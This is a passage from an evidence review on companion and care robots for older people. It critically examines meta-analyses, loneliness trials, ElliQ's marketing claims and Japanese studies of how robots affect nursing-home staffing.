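| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
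| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |

All the averages favour robots, including the one for social skills, which is based entirely on data from autistic children. Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category that includes agitation, anxiety, apathy and delusions, is statistically significant. Kim and Jeon rate that result as low-certainty and all the others as very low-certainty.

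Even the significant result is fragile. Kim and Jeon recalculated it six times, leaving out a different trial each time, and it stayed significant only once. In the other five cases, the p-value rose from 0.04 to between 0.05 and 0.10. Some increase is expected, because five trials usually give weaker evidence than six. The benefit remained, but the data were no longer enough to distinguish it from chance.

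In one of the six trials, Sandra Petersen and her colleagues tested PARO with 61 American residents and concluded that it reduced stress and anxiety. But their table lists the changes in anxiety and depression scores as positive, and larger in the PARO group, which would normally mean that symptoms got worse. Kim and Jeon took the figures to be the size of the improvement. They are probably right, but when they left the trial out to be safe, the average for neuropsychiatric symptoms dropped to 0.40 and was no longer significant, and the average for depression fell from 0.20 to 0.08.

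Three of the six trials used the general symptom inventory, two used agitation scales, and Petersen's used an anxiety scale. All four trials in the agitation average are among these six, and three of them contribute the same scores to both averages. The encouraging numbers for neuropsychiatric symptoms and agitation therefore come largely from the same evidence and are not two separate findings.

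A manager deciding whether to buy a robot can turn the prediction interval for neuropsychiatric symptoms (−0.42 to 1.30) into rough odds. If the true effect varies between homes in a bell-shaped pattern, a new home has about a three-in-four chance of at least a small benefit (0.2 or more) and about a one-in-eight chance that residents do worse with the robot than without it.

Those odds are not bad for something with few known side effects, but they apply to a comparison with usual care. Kim and Jeon's agitation average includes the Australian trial's difference between PARO and usual care, which was about twice the difference between PARO and the toy. Many of the ratings also came from staff who knew about the robot. A manager choosing between a robot and a plush toy can expect a smaller advantage, perhaps none. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet justify routine use, and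 that homes that do use robots should have trained staff run the sessions.

### Why other reviews are more favourable

Several other recent reviews were more positive. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Social Robots on Depression and Loneliness for Older Residents*, pooled eight randomised trials in long-term care and reported large benefits for both depression and loneliness. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, found that loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations across 19 studies, and Satake and colleagues (2026) reported improvements of 0.35 in loneliness and 0.46 in depression.

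Loneliness was not one of Kim and Jeon's seven outcomes, so their results don't contradict any of this. Few randomised trials have measured loneliness. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* found only three in care facilities. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* also found three with older people in any setting, with 190 participants in all. The average benefit was 0.67, about as large as Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's, but the interval ran from a harm of 1.23 to a benefit of 2.57. These three trials were small and disagreed with each other, so they can't settle whether robots reduce loneliness.

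The other reviews got clearer results partly by including weaker studies. Satake and colleagues found too few good comparisons between groups, so they measured only how much people changed between the start and end of using a robot or chatbot. People often join a loneliness study when they feel particularly lonely, and many of them would have felt better anyway. The average improvement on the usual 15-point depression scale was 1.3 points, less than the roughly 2 points needed to detect a real change in one person. Satake and colleagues also note that the few controlled trials showed small differences between groups. Most of their studies involved people living at home without dementia, so their averages are weak evidence about nursing homes.

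Eleven of the 19 studies in Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's review had no control group. Surprisingly, the eight controlled studies showed a larger benefit (0.88) than the uncontrolled ones (0.40). Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take this as a sign that rigorous studies detect the true effect better.

A more likely explanation is that a few small studies had extreme results. The between-study variance was 1.008 for the controlled studies and 0.042 for the uncontrolled ones. Applying the method used for Kim and Jeon's trials to the eight controlled studies gives a prediction interval from a harm of about 1.6 to a benefit of about 3.4, which is too wide to be useful. One of the eight, a Turkish study with 18 hospital patients in each group, found a very large effect. Some of the others tested machines that are closer to a voice assistant than to PARO.

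Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature. They argue that this may not be bias, because a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier. But the average benefit would also be too high if researchers had not published studies that found no effect.

Yen and colleagues' review can't be dismissed on these grounds, since it included only randomised trials. It also covered only residents of long-term care homes, whereas two of the seven trials in Kim and Jeon's depression average involved children with autism or learning difficulties, and another tested a robotic pet with older people living at home. Those three trials lowered the average and have little relevance to nursing homes. However, Yen and colleagues' review included only eight trials, and the staff and residents in them knew who had the robot. It also found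 that group sessions reduced depression more than individual ones, so it is again unclear how much of the benefit comes from the company of other people.

Reviewers' statistical methods also affect the results. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Socially Assistive Robots in Dementia Care*, pooled up to ten randomised trials in people with dementia and found a statistically significant reduction in agitation of 0.26 (interval 0.03 to 0.49). Kim and Jeon's estimate was slightly larger, 0.32, but not significant.

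To get a confidence interval, reviewers multiply the standard error of the average by a factor, traditionally 1.96. That factor is correct if they know how much the true effect varies between trials, but four trials give only a very poor estimate of this. Kim and Jeon therefore used a correction (Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman) that raises the factor to 3.18 for four trials and 2.45 for seven. Dividing the half-width of their interval for agitation (−0.07 to 0.71) by 3.18 gives a standard error of about 0.12. With a factor of 1.96, the interval would be about 0.08 to 0.56, which is statistically significant. (This is approximate because the correction also changes the standard error a little.) Jiang and colleagues' published intervals and p-values fit the factor of 1.96.

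Kim and Jeon used an older method in the first version of their paper and changed it before publication. The change was sensible, because the older method produces too many false positives when there are few trials. As a result, the two reviews report mostly similar, small benefits but differ on how certain those benefits are. Their estimates for depression are 0.30 and 0.20. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on quality of life, cognition or anxiety, which fits Kim and Jeon's results fairly well.

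### What the seal costs for each point of agitation

A small average benefit could still be worth paying for if the robot is cheap to use. Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018) calculated the costs of the Australian trial in *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal*. Over the ten weeks, PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the plush toy cost $37.26 more. Each one-point reduction in agitation on the staff questionnaire cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the toy, so the toy was very slightly better value. Both were much cheaper than published estimates for group activities or sensory therapy, and Mervin and colleagues concluded that both were cost-effective.

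That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The differences in agitation were not statistically significant, so the true reduction could be zero, which would make a cost per point meaningless. The cost figures also imply reductions of about 3.9 points for PARO and 2.9 for the toy, but the adjusted reductions that Moyle and colleagues published were 1.89 and 0.90. With those reductions, PARO would be better value, at about $27 per point compared with about $41 for the toy. Because the ranking depends on which estimates of a non-significant difference are used, the analysis doesn't really show which is better value.

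PARO sessions cost less than $2 each, but that presumably depends on many residents sharing a robotic seal over a long period. A home that buys one and rarely uses it pays far more per session. If the benefit depends on a nurse leading a group, as the Norwegian trial might suggest, the home also has to pay for the nurse's time.

### Robots that can hold a conversation

The studies in Kim and Jeon's review appeared between 2015 and 2024, so they provide very little evidence about companion robots that use an LLM. PARO and the Joy for All pets don't talk, and the CARESSES researchers tested Pepper before LLMs were in common use. Only one of the 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' review used an LLM, and it tested ChatGPT without a robot.

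Better conversation from a robot probably matters least to residents with advanced dementia, who took part in much of the research on PARO and may not be able to follow a long exchange. It could matter a good deal to residents like those in CARESSES, who can talk well and would soon notice a robot repeating itself. A care home buying a talking robot for them in late 2026 would be relying on trials of an older kind of robot, and most of those trials studied a different group of people.

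## Do companion robots reduce loneliness at home?

Few of the care-home trials measured loneliness, but reducing it is the main reason public agencies give robots to older people who live alone. Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they want. Researchers have to ask people how they feel, because someone with few visitors may be content while someone in a busy household may be lonely.

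Researchers most often measure loneliness with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. In Satake and colleagues' review of conversational devices, 10 of the 12 studies that measured loneliness used some version of it. The full version has 20 questions, each with four possible answers. Eleven ask about signs of loneliness, such as lacking companionship, and nine ask about signs of connection and are scored in reverse. Totals run from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean greater loneliness.

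### Why a falling score proves little

Average loneliness scores can fall for reasons other than the robot. People often join a loneliness programme when they feel worst, perhaps soon after a bereavement, and many would have improved anyway.

The people who stay in a study also differ from those who leave. *Reducing loneliness and improving well-being among older adults with animatronic pets* describes a study that gave robotic pets to people identified as lonely in an earlier survey. Loneliness fell, and resilience and sense of purpose improved. But only 63% of participants completed the first two surveys, and only 48% completed all three. People who didn't like the pet had little reason to fill in another survey, so those who did were probably the ones it suited best.

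People also visit the home to deliver the robot, explain it and fix it when it stops working. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, advise programmes to provide a telephone helpline and technicians who can make home visits. For someone who sees almost nobody, these visits may reduce loneliness as much as the robot does.

### The 95% figure for ElliQ

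In August 2023 Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, and New York's Office for the Aging published results from the state's ElliQ programme. Wessling (2023), in *NYSOFA combats aging adult loneliness with ElliQ robot*, reported that the robot had reduced loneliness by 95%. A month later Greg Olsen, who runs the office, gave the same figure to WAMC (2023), a public radio network, and called ElliQ cost-effective. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, repeated the claim in February 2026.

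A 95% reduction in loneliness would be astonishing. Someone who scores 50 on the UCLA scale is 30 points above the minimum. Losing 95% of those points would leave them at 21.5, which would mean giving the least lonely answer to almost every question.

New York's figure almost certainly counts the people who felt less lonely, not how much their loneliness fell. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the blog of ElliQ's maker, reports that the robot reduced loneliness for 95.9% of the people who answered a customer survey. New York's sample was 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and some of them were also in the maker's sample.

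Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ itself conducted the customer survey, using a short questionnaire called CoBot-I-7, after users had lived with it for at least 30 days. Of the 278 users approached, 173 answered. Of those who answered, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot there, so the maker's 95.9% presumably includes people who agreed only somewhat. Fifty-six percent said ElliQ helped them connect with other people.

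People who answered had used ElliQ on more days than people who didn't. If none of the 105 who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share would fall from 80% to about 50%, and the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Neither group would have included people who returned the robot within the first month. The survey also asked people to judge the robot's effect on them, which is harder to do accurately than reporting how they feel. Some may have answered favorably to avoid disappointing the robot, which was asking the questions.

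Above all, nobody surveyed a comparable group without ElliQ. The blog post describes the users as "randomized", but this seems to mean that the company picked people to survey at random, not that it assigned the robots at random. New York still had robots to hand out in September 2023, so it might have got a comparison cheaply by asking people who were waiting for one the same loneliness questions.

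Broadbent and colleagues, who include Intuition Robotics' chief executive, themselves call for randomised trials. Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be a trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else."

MedPath's registry entry *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* describes a randomised trial led by Baycrest, a Toronto centre for older people's health. Half the participants would have ElliQ for eight weeks while the other half waited, and then the waiting group would have it too. The main outcome was the UCLA loneliness score. The organisers aimed for 100 people in Toronto and San Francisco. The entry now lists 54 participants and marks the trial as completed, but it contains no results. Until someone publishes them, the case that ElliQ reduces loneliness depends on what its users say about it.

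### Korean care dolls

The evidence for Hyodol, a soft doll that talks like a grandchild, has a similar gap. Satake and colleagues reviewed two studies of it, one of isolated older people on low incomes in South Korea and one of isolated Korean Americans. Participants in the American study began calling the doll a "grandchild" or "companion" unprompted, and the reviewers suggest that this attachment may have been part of the benefit.

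Attachment to a doll doesn't show that loneliness or depression has fallen, though. The review gives average changes only for people who had a device, and none of its 17 studies used an assessor who didn't know who had one. Human contact also makes the effects of the Korean programmes harder to evaluate. In Yeongdeok County, for example, care staff deliver the robots, so a before-and-after study there could not separate the effect of the robot from that of any extra visits.

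*Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (July 2026) examined older Koreans living alone. Its inclusion of social isolation is useful because none of the studies in Satake and colleagues' review measured that with a validated scale. It used an "explanatory sequential" design, in which researchers collect numerical data first and then interview people to help explain the results. Interviews can reveal why one person talks to a doll every evening and another keeps it in a cupboard, but they can't show how lonely either would have been without one. For that, the numerical part of a study needs a comparison group, which this design doesn't require.

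### Trials with a comparison group

*Effect of a Robotic Pet on Social and Physical Frailty* (2022), by Pollak and colleagues, reports the largest randomised trial of a companion robot for people living at home. The researchers recruited 220 people aged 65 or over at a community hospital in Westchester County, New York. They gave 107 of them a robotic pet, while the other 113 received the usual care after a hospital stay. Thirty days after discharge, the researchers checked for physical frailty, social frailty (roughly, too little contact and activity with other people), depression and cognitive decline.

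The pet made no significant difference to any of these, according to *The impact of a robotic pet on social and physical frailty* (2023), a dissertation on the trial. The journal abstract's main finding is instead that cognition improved among people who enjoyed doing things with their pet. This is weak evidence that the pet improved cognition. Illness and a hospital stay can leave older people temporarily confused, and those who recovered fastest were probably also the most able to enjoy a pet. The control group had no pets, so it has no matching subgroup for comparison.

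The lack of an effect is not conclusive either. With about 110 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. It took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions kept people apart whether or not they had a pet. It also did not measure loneliness directly, so a pet could have made people less lonely without making them less frail.

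A more recent pilot trial was more encouraging. Steven Albert and colleagues enrolled 50 older people, 24 of them with dementia, and their caregivers. Half got a robotic cat or dog immediately and half four weeks later. According to *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2025), the score for positive emotions rose from 40.7 to 45.9 with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 without one. Negative emotions fell slightly in both groups.

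The pet group started three points below the other group and ended 4.3 points above it, a relative gain of 7.3 points. Some of that gain may be a return to normal, since the pet group started lower. The carers who did the scoring also knew who had a pet. Some older people ignored the pet but showed it to visitors and talked about it, and Albert and colleagues think this may be part of how it works. A stuffed animal might start the same conversations, and Albert and colleagues recommend testing one.

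*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, by Hiroshi Murayama and Mai Takase, reports the best home trial of a talking robot. They recruited 73 people in and around Tokyo who lived alone and scored as lonely on a three-question version of the UCLA scale. The average age was 82, and nearly all were women. About half had a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the rest had no robot until the study ended.

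On the full UCLA scale, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Psychological well-being also improved more with the robot, but depression and the amount of contact people had with friends and family did not improve significantly more.

The effect is small, about 0.28 standard deviations. Murayama and Takase planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful and which an earlier trial of PARO had found. Even the top of their confidence interval is below 7 points.

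A larger complication is that BOCCO emo didn't write its own replies. When a participant spoke to it, the robot sent the recording to trained operators, who worked in shifts around the clock and wrote sympathetic replies for it to speak. Relatives could also send messages through it. Participants averaged about 5.5 exchanges a day. The trial is therefore good evidence for a service in which people answer lonely people through a robot, but little evidence about a robot working alone. The operators might have helped as much by telephone.

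Reviews that include more studies don't give a clearer answer. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (2025) found that six of nine studies reported a significant fall in loneliness. But the studies had 32 people on average, and six of the nine took place entirely in care facilities. One of the favourable studies tested storytelling and gymnastics sessions with a robot called PIO among people living alone. Satake and colleagues left that study out of one of their calculations because its reported scores were inconsistent, and noted that its robot group was unusually well educated.

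*Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials, but covered people of any age and any technology, including apps and video calls as well as robots. Across seven trials with 580 people, loneliness fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.59 to a rise of 0.17. There were too few trials to estimate the effect of robots separately. The search ended in August 2024, before the Tokyo trial appeared, but that trial's effect of 0.28 is consistent with these results.

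### Does the body matter?

A voice assistant can hold a conversation, give reminders and play music, and it costs much less than most talking robots. A robot's body should therefore add some benefit to justify the extra cost. Satake and colleagues' review is the best source on this because it covers both kinds of device. Its 17 studies involved older people without dementia. Nine used physical robots, four used voice assistants, two used animated characters on a screen and two used chatbots.

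Ten studies reported enough data on loneliness to go into an average. The figures below are improvements from before to after, in standard deviations.

| Device | Studies | Average improvement in loneliness | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robots | 4 | 0.48 | 0.02 to 0.94 |
| Voice assistants, chatbots and screen characters | 6 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| All devices | 10 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.52 |

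Robots reduced loneliness more on average than devices without a body, but the gap of about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. If the two averages are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.26 to 0.67. The result for robots is also uncertain by itself. Because it rests on only four studies, the stricter method that Kim and Jeon used for care-home trials would widen its interval to roughly −0.3 to 1.2. Under the same method, the result for devices without a body would still be clearly above zero, because those six studies agreed closely. For depression, only two of the nine studies with usable data tested a device without a body, so Satake and colleagues did not compare the two kinds.

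These before-and-after figures include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The Tokyo trial gives a rough idea of how large that could be. Applying Satake and colleagues' method to its robot group alone gives an improvement of about 0.36, almost the same as their overall average. Taking the control group into account reduces this to 0.28. This modest correction removed only the improvement that happens with no attention at all, not the effect of having someone to talk to.

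Besides using different devices, the studies had different participants in different countries, and some ran for three short sessions while others ran for four months. Satake and colleagues treat the comparison as a source of hypotheses. They suggest that robots may have an advantage because their gaze, movement and gestures make people see them as companions, and lonely people lack companionship.

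However, people can also treat a speaker as a companion. In one study of a voice assistant, the participants who were loneliest at the start were the most likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who did so became less lonely. Treating the device as company may have helped, or the loneliest people may have had the most room to improve.

ElliQ differs from a speaker partly in its software. It starts conversations unprompted, which a speaker could also be programmed to do. Its lamp-like head turns and lights up when it talks, but it can't move from its table, and Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can hug it. A body may matter more for PARO or Hyodol, which people hold. To test whether the body matters, researchers would have to give some people a robot and others a speaker with the same voice and conversation. None of the studies described here did that.

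### What language models changed

Older talking robots mostly chose from lines their makers had written, so they could respond well only to topics their makers had foreseen. An LLM lets a robot follow up on whatever the user says and refer back to earlier conversations. Intuition Robotics launched a version of ElliQ with an LLM in January 2024, and Hyodol can now converse through ChatGPT. These features reached ordinary users through 2025 and 2026. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss, a retired administrative assistant in Maryland who got ElliQ in February 2025. The robot asks how she slept and remembers that her cat is called Una. She told AARP's reporter that she exercises more and has met new people since it arrived.

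Research on these newer robots lags well behind the products. The surveys that produced the 95% figure date from 2023, before ElliQ's new version. The review by Satake and colleagues included only one LLM study, a test of ChatGPT without a robot, and the table's figures exclude it because it did not report the average scores needed for the calculation. Satake and colleagues expect LLMs to make these devices more responsive, but they list slow replies, misinformation and privacy as unsolved problems.

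The Tokyo trial is limited evidence of what better conversation might achieve. Its human operators wrote thoughtful replies to each person's worries, and loneliness fell by about three points out of a possible 60. Companies now want LLMs to do roughly the same work at much lower cost. An LLM might do better because it can answer at once and talk for as long as the user likes, or worse if part of the comfort came from knowing that a person had listened.

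Testing is also difficult because the products keep changing. According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks, and outsiders can't see how it learns from its users. People who join a six-month trial near its end could be talking to a noticeably different robot from the one used at the start.

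The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) began recruiting people aged 65 and over in October 2026 for a study of the current ElliQ. Participants will have the robot at home for about eight weeks, and the researchers want to learn how people use it and what doesn't fit into their day (UTMB, *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here*, 2026). Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, said that if ElliQ doesn't suit someone's life, "that is a finding too." But UTMB's announcement tells prospective participants that 95% of users reported feeling less lonely. Murayama and Takase were more careful not to make participants expect that benefit. Their flyer invited people to chat with a robot every day and didn't emphasise loneliness.

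## What changes when nursing homes adopt robots for physical care and monitoring?

Companion robots are mainly for residents, but nursing homes also buy machines that help staff lift or monitor residents. Japan has the best evidence on these machines because its government has helped homes buy them since 2015, and homes have reported on them in an annual national survey since 2016.

The Japanese government wants nursing homes to adopt robots because of a shortage of care workers, which official projections cited by Eggleston and colleagues put at 570,000 by 2040. The work is physically demanding and badly paid. In 2017, hourly-paid care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. About one in seven workers who left the job blamed back pain.

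### What homes bought, and who paid

Transfer aids help a care worker move someone, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. Some are wearable. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* describes the Muscle Suit, which supports the worker's body with air-driven artificial muscles, and HAL, which responds to the wearer's bio-signals. Others stand on the floor or form part of the furniture, such as Resyone, a bed that partly converts into a wheelchair. All of these aids need a care worker, and robots that lift a person without one are still prototypes.

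Mobility aids help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet. Monitoring systems are mostly cameras or bed pads with sensors. Eggleston and colleagues analysed the answers of 857 nursing homes to the 2017 survey.

| Kind of robot | Share of homes with at least one, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Any robot | 26.0% |
| Monitoring | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid | 7.7% (wearable 4.7%, other 3.3%) |
| Mobility aid | 5.3% (more than half of these for bathing) |
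| Communication, such as talking robots | 2.8% |

A year earlier, 17.6% of homes had a robot of any kind. Eggleston and colleagues describe care robots as relatively common in Japan by 2026. But *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites a report that about half of the facilities with such equipment were not using it effectively.

Japan's health and economy ministries have paid companies to develop care robots since 2013. From 2015 the central government also gave each prefecture a fund for improving long-term care, part of which could be used to help homes buy robots. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures were using it this way. The usual ceiling was 100,000 yen per robot until April 2018, when the maximum rose to 300,000 yen. In 2016 the central government also offered up to 3 million yen per home from a separate budget of 5.3 billion yen.

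The subsidy ceiling of 100,000 yen probably favoured sensors, because it covered half the price of a 200,000-yen device but only a tenth of the price of a million-yen lift. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures' subsidy plans predicted which homes had monitoring systems and transfer aids, but barely predicted which had mobility aids.

Homes that adopted robots also differed from the rest before they adopted them. They were larger, had somewhat frailer residents, and were more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising wages to keep staff.

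### Homes surveyed in 2020 and again in 2022

One way to allow for such differences is to follow the same homes over time. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) used surveys of Japanese homes from early 2020 and 2022. Both surveys covered robots, staffing and quality of care, and the second also covered how much of each task robots performed.

Homes that added robots tended to add a few more staff too. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Lee and his colleagues report that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.24% more employees. The association was strongest for monitoring systems. Homes had 7.7 of these on average in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people. Fewer employees left as homes adopted more robots, especially among non-regular workers, who are often part-time and have fewer benefits.

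Robots took over a growing share of the communication, mobility and transfer tasks they were built for. Lee and his colleagues think this let care workers spend more time on tasks that need a human touch. Full-time staff may not have gained as much. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a think tank's summary of an earlier draft, reports 3% fewer full-time care workers alongside the overall increase. Lee also told The Robot Report that robots were associated with lower demand for experienced workers.

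Homes with more robots, particularly monitoring systems, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when a person lies too long in one position. ITIF reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers, 7% fewer night-time falls, and 2% increases in both productivity and revenue. Monitoring could plausibly reduce the use of restraints because staff get an alert when a resident sits up, and reduce pressure ulcers because staff who make fewer checks have more time to turn people in bed.

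Following the same homes over time controls for constant differences between them, such as location, but not for other changes that coincide with adoption. A new manager in 2021 might buy sensors, train staff to prevent sores and discourage restraints, and the data would show all three changes together. The pandemic also hit homes very unevenly between the two surveys. The researchers controlled for management practices and local conditions, including COVID-19, but Eggleston and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers, still describe these results as correlations.

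The one bad result was that homes that adopted mobility robots reported more falls. Lee and his colleagues suggest that vulnerable residents can be at risk when they use new technology to move about more. That is plausible, because someone who spends the day in a chair has few chances to fall while walking. Homes with many unsteady residents may also have been more likely to buy the robots. The finding doesn't show that the robots tipped anyone over, but a home that buys one should expect to supervise its use. To judge whether the extra risk was worth taking, it would need to know how many falls caused injuries and how much more residents walked.

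The lower number of night-time falls is consistent with this, because bed sensors work mainly at night, while residents presumably use walking and bathing aids mostly by day.

### Using subsidies as a natural experiment

Eggleston and colleagues tried to get closer to cause and effect by combining the 2017 survey with differences between prefectures' subsidy plans. Their instrumental variable was the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home, which ranged from zero to 1.16 and averaged 0.21.

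The prefectures' plans affected whether homes had robots. Each additional planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had one by 43 percentage points. Prefectures typically differed by 0.27 planned robots per home, so a home in the prefecture that planned more was about 11.5 points more likely to have a robot (0.27 × 43).

The published estimates imply that homes in the prefecture with more generous subsidies had about 3.2% more care workers than homes in the other prefecture, after adjustment for the homes' other characteristics. If subsidies affect staffing only by putting robots into homes, the whole difference must come from the 11.5% of homes that have a robot because of the subsidy. Dividing 3.2% by 0.115 gives the study's main result, that adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28%.

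By the same method, adopting robots increased the number of nurses by 39% and the total number of employees by 26%. All the growth was in non-regular staff. Adopting homes were 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem, but the estimated effect on staff turnover was not statistically significant. Robots had no significant effect on revenue growth.

These effects are very large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase is about 12 people, ten times the 1.2 that Lee and colleagues found for a doubling of monitoring systems. A simple comparison of similar homes with and without robots in the 2017 data gives a difference of only about 4%, which could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues argue that this comparison is too low because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That could well be true, but the bias would have to be large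 enough to shrink a 28% effect to about 4%. The effect on retention is also large, since only about 32% of homes called retention a problem and a 26-point fall would almost eliminate it.

### Do subsidies affect staffing only through robots?

The division in the last step magnifies any error. If homes in the more generous prefecture had 1% more care workers for some other reason, the estimated effect of robots would rise by almost nine percentage points. The method therefore depends heavily on the assumption that subsidies are connected with staffing only through robots, which economists call the exclusion restriction.

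The same fund also paid for other things, including programmes to recruit care workers. A prefecture keen to help its nursing homes might spend on both robots and recruitment, making their effects hard to separate. Eggleston and colleagues controlled for spending on recruitment and on improving facilities, which deals with much of this problem.

The way prefectures made their plans is a harder problem. According to the study's appendix, municipal governments asked nursing homes whether they intended to adopt robots, built their plans from the answers, and sent those plans to the prefecture, which sent its own plan to the central government. The planned number therefore partly reflects what homes already wanted. If homes in one prefecture were expanding, they might ask for more robots and also hire more staff, and the hiring would look like an effect of the robots. Stanford University's *How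 robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* describes the subsidies as an external nudge that let the researchers "confidently isolate" the effect of robots. The researchers are more cautious and call for further work on cause and effect.

Prefectures with and without subsidies did not differ significantly, at the usual 5% level, in income, unemployment, ageing or the difficulty of hiring. But this comparison covered only 47 prefectures and used about 20 characteristics at once, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

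The estimates below show how the result changes as the researchers account for more characteristics of the homes, which is a more revealing check. They are in natural logarithms, so an estimate of 0.28 means about 32% more workers.

| Characteristics held constant | Effect on all care workers | Effect on non-regular care workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.47 | −0.21 |
| Prefecture's population and economy | −0.11 | 0.57 |
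| Also the home's type, ownership and location | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| Also the number of residents at each level of need | 0.28 | 1.42 |
| Also other equipment and management practices | 0.28 | 1.06 |

Taking account of residents raised the estimate from about zero to 0.28, roughly three times its margin of statistical error. If the subsidy plans were as good as random, this adjustment would have made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it. Homes in prefectures with generous subsidies were apparently smaller or had less frail residents than otherwise similar homes elsewhere. Comparing homes with the same number of residents is reasonable, since staffing depends on that number. But if the prefectures differed in something this basic, they may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure.

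The increase in non-regular workers is more robust, appearing in every row except the first, but its size is hard to believe. Taken literally, the estimate of 1.06 means that a home with a robot has nearly three times as many non-regular care workers.

The method also can't show which kind of robot matters. Eggleston and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind separately, but they had only one instrument, so each estimate attributes the whole effect of the subsidy to a single kind of robot. For transfer aids, this implies almost 19 times as many non-regular care workers, which is not credible.

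The analysis could not be repeated for 2018 because subsidies had by then spread so widely that prefectures no longer differed enough. The evidence that robots cause homes to hire more therefore depends on a single year, 2017. The survey also counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff.

### The missing finding on nurses' pay

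The first version of the study, released in January 2021, had identical staffing estimates. In its abstract, Eggleston and colleagues also reported that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses, a finding that is no longer prominent. Those wages fell by about 22%, and the share of homes' revenue spent on wages fell by 7.7 percentage points.

Nurses may have earned less because monitoring systems reduced the need for night rounds, so they worked fewer night shifts, or because more of them had gone part-time. The study had no data on hours to test either explanation. Nurses might have welcomed fewer nights even at lower pay, or they might not have had a choice.

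The May 2026 working paper gives the estimate for nurses' wages only in an appendix table, where it is slightly larger (−0.27, or about 24% lower pay). The appendix refers readers to a discussion of it in the main text, which no longer has one. The abstract of the article Eggleston and colleagues published in August 2026 doesn't mention wages and concludes that robots "do not necessarily harm workers or care quality".

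The estimate that nurses' pay fell by a quarter comes from the same survey, the same instrument and much the same calculation as the staffing estimates. Dropping it as implausible is understandable, since few nurses would stay in a job after such a pay cut. But if it is too large to believe, there is reason to doubt the size of the staffing effect too, and if it is right, any account of how robots affect workers should include it.

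### A home that gave its robots up

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in one care home, he told AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, in a published conversation titled *Relatives and Robots*. He watched how staff worked before any robots arrived, how they used three of them, and what happened after the robots left. The three were Hug, a lifting machine that raises a seated person and supports them during a transfer, the robot seal PARO, and SoftBank's talking humanoid, Pepper. Wright (2023) describes the study in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

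The home's director concluded that none of the three robots saved enough labour to keep, although the staff had seemed very likely to benefit from them. Most had back pain, and they might lift the same resident eight times a day. Wright, quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, writes that the robots "themselves required care". Staff had to fetch them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use, clean them and put them away.

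*Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a systematic review, describes one study in which nurses who spent more effort keeping robots running also felt more time pressure, and another in which nurses were more satisfied with their jobs if they felt that robots let them concentrate on nursing. Both effects could occur in the same nursing home, depending on the robot.

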